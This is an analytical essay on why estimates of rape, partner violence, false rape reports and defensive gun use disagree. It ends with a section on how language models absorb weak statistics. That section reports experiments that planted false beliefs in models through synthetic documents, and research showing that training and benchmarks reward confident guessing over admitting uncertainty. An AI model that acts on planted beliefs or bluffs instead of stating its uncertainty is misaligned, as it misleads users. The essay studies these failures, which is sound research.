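The difference in the first row is enough to make it impossible to compare 2.8 per 1,000 with 1.1%. A fairer comparison uses Tapp and Coen's count of victims from the old version of the crime survey. Even if all 389,370 victims had been female, they would have made up only 0.27% of women and girls aged 12 or over. CDC's rate for rape alone is about four times that. The real gap must be wider, because some of the 389,370 victims were male and some had experienced assaults other than rape.

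No study has measured how much each cause contributes to this gap. Fisher found a tenfold difference, larger than the fourfold one here, which suggests that the screening questions and framing together could account for the whole gap. The comparison is limited, though, because she studied students in 1997 and CDC surveys adults of all ages. Telescoping and the greater privacy of a web survey probably raise CDC's estimate. Nonresponse could raise or lower either survey's estimate.

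The surveys differ even more on violence by partners. According to PreventConnect's *NISVS IPV Newly Released Intimate Partner Violence Data Brief* (2026), CDC estimates that 6.7 million women and 2.8 million men experienced physical violence, contact sexual violence or stalking by a partner in the past year. (How to compare the men's and women's totals is disputed.) The crime survey estimates that 416,580 people were victims of violent crime by a partner in 2024. CDC's combined total is about 23 times as high, but much of the gap comes from what each agency counts. CDC includes stalking, which the crime survey doesn't count as violence, and asks specifically about slaps, pushes and shoves.

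### Is one survey too low or the other too high?

In 2014 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Estimating the Incidence of Rape and Sexual Assault*, a review by an expert panel. The panel concluded that the old crime survey was very likely undercounting both offences. It pointed to the survey's crime framing, the lack of privacy in household interviews and terms such as "rape" that respondents may understand differently. It also said that the sample was badly designed for measuring such rare events. A badly designed sample makes an estimate less precise but not necessarily too low, so the case for an undercount depends on the other three problems. The panel recommended a separate survey on rape and sexual assault, with behaviourally specific questions and more privacy.

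By then the Bureau of Justice Statistics had begun a long redesign of the main survey in response to earlier reviews by the same council. *The Future of the NCVS* describes this work, which included tests of new ways to measure rape and sexual assault. In 2024 the bureau randomly assigned about half of the households in its sample to the old questionnaire and half to the new one. The following table gives the rates per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, and the share of each crime that victims said the police knew about.

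| | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Reported to police (old questionnaire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | 24% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | 40% |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | 69% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | 73% |

The new questionnaire found 60% more rape and sexual assault but no more robbery. The crime analyst Jeff Asher notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) that the increase was generally larger for crimes that victims often do not report. We would expect this pattern if the old questions missed incidents that people find hard to disclose or do not think of as crimes.

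The size of the increase is uncertain. Sampling error alone gives the 3.2 a range of about 2.3 to 4.1, and the 2.0 also has a margin of error. The share of rapes reported to the police is volatile too, and was 46% a year earlier. The bureau also rewrote the whole questionnaire, so the new questions on rape may not explain the whole rise. Still, this was a random split of one sample in one year, so it is better evidence of an undercount than any comparison between the two agencies.

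The redesign also brings the agencies' estimates closer together. In the old version, each victim of rape or sexual assault reported about 1.4 incidents on average. If that still holds, the 804,180 incidents in 2025 involved about 560,000 people, and CDC's number of women is about 2.4 times as high. This rough calculation suggests that a good part of the original gap came from how the Justice Department asked its questions. The old and new figures do not form a single series, so the move from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.8 in 2025 does not show a rise in rape. Within the new version, the rate went from 3.2 to 2.8, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

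Critics have disputed CDC's survey since its first results came out in 2011. Sommers, the critic of feminist statistics at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in *The Washington Post* in 2012 that the survey greatly overstated the problem. She objected to the low response rate, then about 30%, and to a question about sex when the respondent was "drunk, high, drugged, or passed out and unable to consent". A woman who had been drunk but able to consent might have answered yes. Sommers also thought CDC should not have counted sex after false promises or persistent pressure as sexual violence.

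The objection about alcohol was reasonable, and CDC's current definition, which refers to someone "too drunk" to consent, is somewhat clearer. But alcohol explains little of the current gap. If we exclude rape involving alcohol or drugs and count only completed or attempted forced penetration, the annual figure drops from 1.1% to 1.0% and the lifetime figure from 21.0% to 18.4%. The complaint about pressure and false promises does not apply to the rape figures, because CDC counts those cases separately as sexual coercion. It does apply to contact sexual violence, the category behind the claim about nearly half of women.

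The response rate is a stronger objection now than it was in 2012, because it has fallen by almost half. Critics can also fairly object that CDC's survey has neither the crime survey's repeat interviews nor its detailed report on each incident. CDC does ask about the use of force and about the perpetrator when a respondent answers yes, so Fisher's finding that only 90 of 325 incidents still counted after follow-up questions does not apply directly to CDC's survey, but it does show why such questions matter. Leemis and colleagues caution readers against comparing the latest results with earlier ones, because CDC changed its questions, its sample and its method of contact. The survey therefore cannot yet show whether rape is becoming more or less common.

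There is good evidence, including a randomised comparison, that the old crime survey's estimates were too low. The case that CDC's annual figure is too high rests on plausible sources of error, but nobody has measured their size, and other weaknesses in the survey could make the figure too low. In a policy debate, it would be reasonable to say that CDC estimates that around 1% of American women experience completed or attempted rape in a year, that the Justice Department's count is considerably lower, and that the difference has more to do with methods than with disagreement about the facts of particular cases.

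### How the World Health Organization makes a global estimate

The World Health Organization (WHO) combines surveys from around the world, even though two agencies in one country can differ this much. In November 2025, it estimated that nearly one in three women aged 15 or over, about 840 million, have experienced violence from a partner or sexual violence from someone else. It also estimated that 11%, or 316 million, had experienced violence from a partner in the previous 12 months. These estimates are for 2023 and draw on surveys from 168 countries. WHO's previous lifetime estimate, for 2018, was 30%, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 26% to 34%.

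WHO begins by selecting surveys that drew representative samples and asked about specific acts. Asking about specific acts removes one of the biggest sources of disagreement, because respondents don't have to decide what "abuse" or "rape" means before answering. But the surveys still differ in other ways. Some asked only about physical violence or only about the current husband, many included no one over 49, and some are more than 20 years old.

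In a 2022 paper, Mathieu Maheu-Giroux and colleagues described the statistical model that deals with these differences. The model first adjusts each result towards a common definition. Suppose a country asked only about physical violence by a partner and found a rate of 20%. If surveys elsewhere show that including sexual violence raises the total by about a tenth, the model treats the country's result as roughly 22%. It handles missing age groups similarly, using the pattern from places that interviewed older women.

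The model then combines data from countries within each region. A country with several large, recent surveys gets an estimate close to its own data, while one with a single small survey gets an estimate closer to its regional average. If a country has no suitable survey, the model estimates a value from the region's data, with a wide margin of uncertainty. WHO weights the results by the number of women in each country to get the global figure.

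This is a far better basis for "one in three" than the 1999 average of assorted polls behind the One Billion Rising slogan. The definition is explicit, and other researchers can test the adjustments. But the uncertainty interval covers only the sources of uncertainty included in the model, such as sampling error and variation between countries. If women in most countries conceal some of the violence from interviewers, the survey estimates will be too low, and combining more surveys won't correct this. WHO regards this as a particular problem for sexual violence by people other than partners, on which it also has less data.

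Many campaigns also use the figure too broadly. It can support a claim about how common violence against women is worldwide, but not a comparison between a country without a survey and its neighbours, because the model estimated that country's rate from theirs.

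## Which disputed figures about violence can be narrowed down?

Knowing why studies disagree sometimes makes it possible to reach a usable answer. People disagree less about whether women are as violent as men towards their partners once they say what they are measuring. The share of rape reports that investigators prove false also falls in a fairly narrow range, though most people want to know how many reports are false, whether or not investigators can prove it. Estimates of how often Americans defend themselves with guns, however, still differ by a factor of more than 30.

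### Are women as violent as men towards their partners?

Murray Straus, Gelles's colleague, created the most widely used questionnaire on partner violence, the Conflict Tactics Scale, in the 1970s. It lists things people do during disagreements with a partner, from discussing the issue calmly to slapping them, beating them up, or using a knife or gun. People report how often they and their partner did each one in the past year. Researchers usually compare the shares of men and women who committed at least one violent act.

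In an interview for the documentary Power and Control (2010), Straus recalled that his early papers had reported a statistic on women's violence without discussing it. He took notice after a 1975 national survey found that about the same percentage of women as men hit their partners. Groups that campaign for male victims often cite this result, and many people who work with battered women reject it.

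Critics object that a man who breaks his wife's jaw and a woman who slaps her husband each count as one violent partner on the scale. The original version did not ask about injuries, and a simple count of acts does not show who was defending themselves or who lives in fear.

These omissions make a large difference. In 2000 the psychologist John Archer pooled studies of aggression between partners and compared the sexes on both acts and injuries. A similar comparison is possible with the CDC's 2010 survey, in which the agency asked whether partner violence had caused fear, injury, missed work or other effects. The table combines these results with the Bureau of Justice Statistics' estimates of killings by partners.

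| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Used physical aggression against a partner (Archer) | About equal, with women slightly more likely |
| Injured by a partner (Archer) | 62% of the injured were women |
| Ever experienced rape, physical violence or stalking by a partner (CDC, 2010) | 35.6% of women, 28.5% of men |
| The same, with fear, injury or another effect (CDC, 2010) | 28.8% of women, 9.9% of men |
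| Killed by a partner (United States, 2021) | About 1,700 women and girls, 1,100 men and boys |

The sociologist Michael Johnson proposed in 1995 that researchers were studying two different problems. In what he later called situational couple violence, an argument escalates and one or both partners become violent. In intimate terrorism, one partner uses violence, along with threats, isolation or control of money, to try to control the other. Johnson argued that general surveys mostly find situational couple violence, in which men and women take part at similar rates, while refuges and courts mostly see intimate terrorism, in which the perpetrators are mainly men.

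An invented example shows how both groups of researchers could be right. Suppose that in 100 couples both partners hit each other during arguments, and that in another 10 couples one partner terrorises the other. In nine of those 10, the violent partner is the man. A survey would count 109 violent men and 101 violent women, which are nearly equal numbers. A refuge that took in only the terrorised partners would house nine women for every man. Researchers still disagree about how far men outnumber women as perpetrators of controlling violence in surveys of both sexes.

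Straus (2010) replied to his critics in *Thirty Years of Denying the Evidence on Gender Symmetry in Partner Violence* by citing more than 200 studies that found similar rates of violence by men and women. He also argued that most partner violence is mutual and that self-defence explains only a small part of it for either sex. This is a good answer to the claim that women only hit back. It does not answer the point about injuries, and Straus accepted that women suffer more of them. The number of studies also does not settle whether counting acts is the right measure, since many of them used his scale or a similar one.

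Straus's practical conclusion was that prevention programmes should address violence by women as well. He did not want the police to step back. The abstract of his article *Why the Overwhelming Evidence on Partner Physical Violence by Women* (2009) states that serious cases still require the justice system. A careful expert could therefore answer the question like this:

> In general surveys, similar shares of women and men report hitting a partner, and often both partners have done so. Women are more often injured, frightened or killed. Anyone who quotes a ratio should say which of these it measures.

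### How many rape reports are false?

A 2006 review by the legal scholar Philip Rumney listed 20 estimates of the share of rape reports that are false, ranging from 1.5% to 90%. In *False Allegations of Sexual Assault* (2010), Lisak, Gardinier and colleagues examined the best-known ones and found weak figures on both sides. Susan Brownmiller's feminist book *Against Our Will* (1975) gave 2%, citing a New York police study whose only trace is a judge's remark at a bar association meeting.

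People who think false rape reports are common often cite 41%, from a 1994 paper by the sociologist Eugene Kanin. He relied on one police department's decisions in 109 cases over nine years in a small Midwestern city. The department counted a report as false if the woman admitted it was, but it also offered every complainant a lie detector test. Police chiefs' guidelines now oppose such tests, and Lisak and colleagues warn that the tests can push hesitant victims into dropping out of the case.

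Much of the remaining variation comes from treating "unfounded" as another word for "false". US police may also use "unfounded" for a truthful report of something that does not meet the legal definition of the crime, and many departments have used it for cases with little evidence or an uncooperative victim. In Toronto in 1970, police classed 74 of 116 rape reports (64%) as unfounded. Researchers who read the files found evidence in 12 cases (10%) that no rape had occurred. Someone other than the alleged victim had made five of those reports, leaving seven (6%) made by the alleged victim.

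A much larger British study found the same problem in 2005. Police had classed 216 of 2,643 reports (8.2%) as false. Some of those decisions rested on the complainant's drinking, mental illness or inconsistent statements. When the researchers applied the police's own rules, which required a credible admission or strong evidence, only 67 cases (2.5%) qualified.

For their own study, Lisak and colleagues examined all 136 sexual assaults reported to the police at one US university over ten years. They coded a report as false only if a thorough investigation had produced evidence that the assault did not happen. Eight reports met this test. Another 48 led to a referral for prosecution or discipline, or to some other action by the university. In 61 cases nothing further happened, for reasons such as a lack of evidence or the victim's withdrawal, and 19 contained too little information to classify.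 The percentage depends on which of these cases go into the calculation:

| Calculation | Share false |
|---|---|
| 8 of all 136 reports | 5.9% |
| 8 of the 117 reports with enough information to classify | 6.8% |
| 8 of the 56 reports that were either proved false or led to action | 14.3% |
| All 136 reports, if a tenth of the 80 unresolved ones were also false | 11.8% |

None of these is the true rate of false reporting. The 14.3% figure would be right only if the unresolved cases contained the same mix of true and false reports as the others, and every case that led to action was genuine. The last row is based on a guess. If half of the unresolved reports were false, the result would be 35%, and the study's data can't rule this out.

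This is why the "proved false" figure is best read as a minimum. If someone invents an assault with no witnesses and never admits the lie, police may have no way to disprove it, and the case stays unresolved. Even this minimum can be a little too high, because police sometimes get a retraction from a real victim. Lisak and colleagues call one of their eight cases ambiguous because the woman took back her report but may have mislabelled a real incident.

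Later work has not changed the figure much. In 2016, Claire Ferguson and John Malouff pooled seven studies that used a strict definition of a false report and found a rate of 5.2%, according to Nuzzo's *False Rape Allegations in the United States, 2006-2010*. They cautioned that reports that did not meet this definition were not necessarily all true.

Campaigners often lose that caution, though NSVRC (2012), from a US resource centre on sexual violence, fairly summarises the research by putting false reports at 2% to 10%. MNCASA's *Research finds most sexual assault reports to be true*, a page from a Minnesota coalition against sexual assault, overstates the evidence in its title. The studies it relies on show that investigators proved few reports false. They did not test whether most reports were true, although that may well be the case.

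MNCASA also writes that the range matches false reporting for other crimes. Nuzzo, who is more sceptical of the campaigners, gives US figures of 0.95% for assault and 1.16% for all crimes together, well below the rate for rape. Such national figures depend on police classifications, so they have the same weakness as the Toronto numbers. A fair reply to someone who asks how many rape reports are false would be:

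Studies that check the evidence usually find that 2% to 10% of reports to the police are provably false. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because many cases end without enough evidence to tell. Those unresolved cases do not show that a large share of reports are invented, but they have not been proved true either.

### How often do Americans defend themselves with guns?

*Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995) estimated that Americans use guns in self-defence 2.2 to 2.5 million times a year. In early 1993, interviewers telephoned random households and surveyed 4,977 adults anonymously. They asked whether anyone in the household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, even without firing it, and then whether this had happened in the past 12 months.

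Kleck and Gertz counted a reported defensive gun use only if the person had confronted somebody, named a crime that seemed to be under way, and at least mentioned the gun or pointed it. They did not judge whether the person had acted lawfully. About 1.33% of adults met these conditions for the past year, the equivalent of 66 people in the sample, so each of them added almost 40,000 uses to the national total.

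The Justice Department's crime survey gives a far lower number. McDowall, Wiersema and colleagues calculated in 2024 that it recorded an average of 61,000 to 65,000 defensive incidents a year over four periods from 1987 to 2021. The survey covers crimes whether or not the police heard of them. Supporters of gun rights sometimes wrongly dismiss its figure because, as American Rifleman's *CDC Restores Basic Armed Citizen Data* puts it, such estimates "only cite reported crimes".

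Kleck and Gertz had better objections to the crime survey. Its interviewers never ask directly about using a gun. They ask people what they did to protect themselves, and only if those people have already said that they were victims of a crime. The interviewers also work for the government and know the household's address. In 1992, 88% of the violent crimes in the survey took place away from the victim's home, where carrying a gun was often illegal, so mentioning the gun could have meant confessing to an offence.

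They also cited an estimate that the survey might count fewer than one in 33 rapes. Researchers on sexual violence have long made a similar complaint. People who trust the crime survey on guns or on rape, but not on both, need a reason for the difference.

### How a few wrong answers can swamp the right ones

In a 1997 critique, David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, argued that surveys tend to overestimate rare events. For example, suppose that 0.1% of people have had some experience and all of them report it, but 1% of everyone else wrongly says yes. A survey of 100,000 people would then get 100 true yes answers and 999 false ones. Its estimate would be about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate.

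People can answer wrongly without lying. Some may misremember when an incident happened, and others may regard a fight they helped to start as self-defence. In *Defensive Gun Uses*, Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig point out that a survey can greatly overestimate gun use even if no real user reports it. In the example, the 999 wrong answers alone would give a figure ten times too high.

The same survey can instead underestimate a common experience. Suppose that 20% of people have had the experience, half of them don't report it, and 1% of everyone else still wrongly says yes. Of 100,000 people, 10,000 would answer yes correctly and 800 wrongly. The survey's estimate would be 10.8%, a little over half the true figure.

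Both cases follow from one formula. If *p* is the true share, *s* is the share of real cases who say yes, and *f* is the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes, then:

reported share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If half of victims don't disclose the violence in a survey and 1% of non-victims wrongly report it, the two errors cancel out when the true share of victims is about 2%. The survey overcounts when the true share is lower and undercounts when it is higher. CDC's estimate that 1.1% of women experience rape in a year is therefore also sensitive to a few wrong answers, while its lifetime figure of 21% is much less so.

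The formula does not show which error is larger in a real survey. Kleck and Gertz replied in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation* (1997) that Hemenway had assumed his conclusion by choosing a very low true rate. Their respondents had to give up to 19 consistent answers to invent an incident, but only had to say "no" to hide one. In their own example, 5,000 people include 96 real gun users, half of whom stay silent, while 10 other people make false claims. The survey would then report 58 cases, or 1.16% (the article misprints this as 1.32%), when the true rate was 1.92%.

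Their evidence for so few false claims came from studies that compared what people said about illegal drugs with chemical tests. In one group of 114 people under arrest, 85 tested positive for cocaine, and 61 of those had denied using it. None of the 29 who tested negative had claimed to use it. The denials are good evidence that people hide illegal behaviour. But if 1% of non-users made false claims, we would expect only about 0.3 false claims among 29 people, so we can learn almost nothing from finding none.

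In another of their studies, one of 86 people reported drug use that a hair test did not confirm. Kleck and Gertz treat this as close to zero, but it is more than 1%, about the rate Hemenway's argument requires. One case is far too few to establish a rate, and the hair test could have missed light use. Even so, the drug studies do not settle the dispute in Kleck and Gertz's favour.

Hemenway also compared Kleck and Gertz's results with other records. Their survey implied more defensive gun uses during burglaries than the crime survey's total for burglaries of occupied homes. It also implied that defenders thought they had wounded or killed about 207,000 people a year, far more than hospital records suggest. Kleck and Gertz answered that the crime survey misses many burglaries, that wounded criminals avoid hospitals, and that these calculations relied on very small groups of respondents. The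 last point is fair, but it also means their survey provides little reliable detail about what happened in these incidents.

A later survey for the National Institute of Justice gave 2.45 million defensive gun uses a year, close to the original result. Kleck and Gertz called this strong confirmation. Cook and Ludwig, who analysed the survey, worried that it might have repeated the original error, because similar questions asked by telephone can produce the same kinds of wrong answers. Cook, Ludwig and Hemenway objected in *The gun debate's new mythical number* (1997) that 2.5 million was well above their best estimate of 1.3 million gun crimes a year. But people also use guns against unarmed attackers, which weakens that comparison. In Kleck and Gertz's survey, only one in six defenders said that their opponent had a gun.

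### What newer surveys add

The newest high estimate is about 2.2 million defensive gun uses a year, from a survey of 51,398 adults by William English, a political economist at Georgetown University. English (2026) presented the estimate to the US Supreme Court in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, in support of people challenging bans on certain rifles. In his survey, 37.6% of gun owners said they had ever used a gun defensively. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for people who wrongly say they have used a gun this way.

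His respondents may not represent the country well. According to the flyingpenguin blog post *2026 National Firearms Survey of AR-15 Hunters Who Don't Exist*, his data imply that 36 million Americans hunt every year, while the federal government counts 14 million. The error on hunting may not carry over to self-defence, but the gun-use figure has no similar outside count to check it against.

Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, surveyed 3,000 adults with access to a gun, and only 8.3% reported ever having used one defensively. English's figure may be higher partly because the question covered defending property as well as people. Anestis and colleagues call estimates in the millions implausible, but their data do not support the crime survey's figure either. In the past year, 0.7% of their respondents had shown a gun to someone threatening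 them. About 38% of the adults they contacted had access to a gun, or roughly 100 million people nationally, so about 700,000 people a year would have done this. That is more than ten times the crime survey's count, although it is based on just 20 respondents.

News reports cannot provide the missing total. In *Defensive gun use*, Hemenway, Shawah and Lites (2022) read reports of 418 incidents from 2019 and found that the defender had fired in almost 90% of them. But in English's survey, defenders did not fire in 76% of incidents. Journalists probably hear about shootings and miss most cases in which somebody only shows a gun.

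Even a perfect count of defensive gun uses would include some acts that a court might not accept as self-defence. In a long-running study of young people, *Dual pathways of concealed gun carrying and use from adolescence to adulthood*, nearly 30% of those who had used a gun defensively described a first incident in which the other person was neither committing a crime nor arguing or fighting with them.

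Campaigners on each side treat one end of the range as established. Everytown (2025), a gun-control group, stated that there are about 69,000 defensive uses a year, based on the crime survey. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, welcomed a CDC web page that again gives a range of 60,000 to 2.5 million, and then quoted a 2013 report whose range starts at about 500,000. The CDC page took its numbers from other people's research, so its name adds no new evidence. An expert whom both groups asked for a number could say:

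The government's crime survey yields an estimate of about 60,000 defensive gun uses a year, but it has no direct question about them. Surveys with a direct question have produced estimates above two million. The lower estimate probably misses many cases, and a small share of wrong answers could account for most of the higher one. Nobody has shown where the true number lies between them, or how many of these uses were lawful.

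## Does training teach a model how good a figure's source was?

Experts can answer questions about defensive gun use carefully because they know how each survey produced its estimate. A language model's pretraining data includes the same estimates, but pretraining rewards only predicting text. The model therefore learns to track a figure's origin only where doing so makes the next words easier to predict.

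### What prediction rewards

Here is an invented example. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a training collection discuss the claim that 70% of the world's poor are women. Of these, 950 state it flatly and 50 dispute it. The training software penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gives a flat statement the probability *q*, its average penalty is:

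penalty = −0.95 × ln(*q*) − 0.05 × ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.20, when *q* is 0.95, the share of documents that state the claim flatly. A model that reflected the view of the UN's statisticians and gave a flat statement a probability of only 5% would have a penalty of about 2.85. Training would push that probability back towards 95%, because the formula has no term for whether the figure is right.

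The model also sees the words before the claim, which give away what kind of document it is reading. Suppose the 1,000 documents divide up like this:

| How the document opens | State the claim flatly | Dispute it | Best prediction of a flat statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a campaign appeal | 594 | 6 | 99% |
| Like a fact-check | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Any other way | 352 | 8 | 98% |

The best predictor almost always continues "Poverty has a woman's face. Donate today" with the 70% figure, but it disputes the figure nine times out of ten after "Fact check: are most of the world's poor women?" The two responses don't conflict, because it is predicting two kinds of document. To predict the fact-checks well, it has to learn something about the figure's missing source. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fundraising speech may never prompt it to use that knowledge.

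Developers can change the balance by choosing what goes into the collection. If a filter removed 900 of the flat statements, the two sides would be equal in number. Filtering can make pretraining reflect source quality, but only crudely, since a filter that keeps reputable publishers would also keep UNDP's 1995 report.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in its training text. The paper contrasted imitative falsehoods with ordinary mistakes, such as when GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that learned its training text better would make fewer ordinary mistakes, but it might repeat more popular myths.

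TruthfulQA tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. Larger models generally did worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

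Two features of the test exaggerate the problem. Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right and used the rest as a guide for writing more, so 58% is not its accuracy in ordinary use. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which raised the scores of small models that said very little. However, when they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, which supports their explanation that the models were imitating human errors and not just failing because of odd wording.

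Lin and colleagues expected that further training on truthfulness would help more than extra size, and later work supports this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, scored about 85 on TruthfulQA. It had retrieved documents to work from, so its score is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 58%. Even so, the old finding that bigger models are less truthful is not a reliable guide to today's chatbots.

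Popular myths are the easiest falsehoods to train out of a model, because many pages debunk them. Far fewer pages question the claim that women own 2% of the world's land. Lin and colleagues warned that a good score on their test, TruthfulQA, would not show that a model was truthful in a specialised field.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

In principle, learning to predict text could teach a model to trust some sources more than others. If figures from statistical agencies usually agree with the rest of the training text and figures from anonymous posts usually don't, the model can predict text better by learning more from the agencies. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model.

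Researchers gave famous people made-up names, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text contained definitions of these names and, separately, questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers elsewhere in the text, and definitions with the second never did. They then trained the model on definitions of new names, without any questions or answers about them. The model learned more from the new definitions that carried the reliable tag.

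The effect was small, though it grew with the size of the model. In one variation, only 95% of the definitions tagged reliable were true, and 95% of those tagged unreliable were false. The model learned the false definitions tagged reliable more readily than the true ones tagged unreliable. If real pretraining works in a similar way, a model would learn a bad number in a UN report more readily because of all the good numbers in other UN reports.

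Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity as it answered a question, which tag had come with the definition. The classifier failed in the main version of the experiment. The tag had affected what the model learned, but the model apparently kept no usable record of it. The classifier succeeded when the made-up name came before the tag, so information about the source is not always lost.

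These were toy data, and one result remains unexplained. When tested directly on who each name stood for, the model did better with a third tag that was new to it than with the reliable tag.

Developers could make sources easier to learn by labelling them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which a model answered questions about useful training documents better when those documents began with a fixed string of text. A web address could serve as such a label, although "useful" in that experiment depended on how often documents covered a subject, not on whether they were accurate.

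In 2024, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues took a more direct approach called source-aware training. They gave each training document an identifier, then trained the model to cite the identifier of a document that supported its answer. This worked on synthetic data. A user could follow such a citation to find where a figure appeared in the training data, but for the 70% claim it might lead only to a charity's web page.

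### Does a warning stop a model from learning a false claim?

More recent experiments with larger models and more realistic documents are less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, including a false result for Kansas's 2022 vote on abortion and the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages.

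The model usually repeated the more plausible claims, applied them in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them. It typically adopted the claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. That threshold comes from brief extra training on one subject, so it can't be used to estimate how many web pages would have to contain a figure for a model to learn it in pretraining.

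Slocum and colleagues then rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody identifiable. Changing the source made no real difference. Krasheninnikov's tags probably mattered because they helped the model predict other text. Slocum's documents all supported the same claim, so attention to its source would not have improved prediction. A zombie statistic is closer to Slocum's case when nearly every document that mentions it supports it.

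The researchers added a warning to the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false.

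According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the Learn2Discern benchmark separates misjudging a source from failing to act on a correct judgement. The Llama model is an example of the second failure, because it could judge the documents correctly when asked, but training on them changed its answers anyway. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open models did respond to source labels in documents given with a question, although repetition could override the preference.

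Slocum's documents differed from fact-checks, so it would be wrong to conclude that fact-checks spread the figures they debunk. Below the warning, the documents still presented the false claim as true throughout, like an old news story with a correction at the top and the text left unchanged. A fact-check argues against the claim and usually offers something in its place. The bushfire experiment described earlier is a better guide to the effect of fact-checks, because the model trained on corrected posts rarely repeated the story about arson arrests.

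Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number in the posts and its description separately. They trained copies of Qwen3.5 on passages that gave either the correct count of 24 or the inflated 183, and that referred either to charges for allegedly lighting fires deliberately or to "arrests for arson". The table shows how many of the 12 answers in each condition stated that there had been arrests for arson.

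| | Count of 24 | Count of 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Described as charges | 0 | 0 |
| Described as arrests for arson | 7 | 8 |

The wording produced the false story even with the correct number. The model trained on 183 with the word "charges" gave the inflated number in 5 of its 12 answers but never mentioned arrests for arson. The samples are tiny, but the pattern matters because many weak figures began as sound counts of something else. A developer who corrected only the numbers in the training text would leave the wrong description in place.

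How deeply a model learns a claim also seems to depend on how varied the documents are. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight open models, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Kimi families, on 1,000 simple statements for each of several false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 96% of the time. They then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used those answers to pick a capital. The program picked the false one only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than it did after the models were trained on true statements.

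Slocum and colleagues similarly found that training on paraphrases of one text was enough to change a model's answers to direct questions, but that training on varied documents did much more to spread a claim into related tasks. A popular statistic such as the 70% figure already appears in varied documents, because it is repeated in reports, speeches and interviews.

### What post-training adds

Developers can include post-training examples that explain where a number came from. In the invented case of 1,000 documents, these would teach the model to answer a plain question more like a fact-check and less like a campaign appeal. This works only if the model learned in pretraining that the source was missing, or if the people writing the examples knew it was.

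Post-training also rewards answers that people like. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, and use its scores as rewards. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so the scoring model learns that preference and passes it on to the language model. The language model may then get a higher reward for answering "about 70%" than for explaining why nobody knows the figure.

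There is good evidence that post-training makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after post-training: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by 13 points. After post-training, the gap in the usual chat format was about 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 42 points for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, up from 6 points for each.

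The study does not isolate the effect of raters' preferences, and it used exam questions, which have agreed answers, unlike disputed social statistics. It also used the probability a model gave to each option, which chatbot users never see. Still, it shows that the same training can make a model more accurate while making its probabilities a less reliable guide to whether its answers are right.

### Does rewarding guesses explain weak figures?

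Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer another reason for overconfidence. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point if it guesses, and no chance if it says "I don't know". Developers who want high scores will therefore tend to favour models that guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

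The reasoning about scores is sound, and it remains central to the version Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The reasoning identifies an incentive but does not show how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from it.

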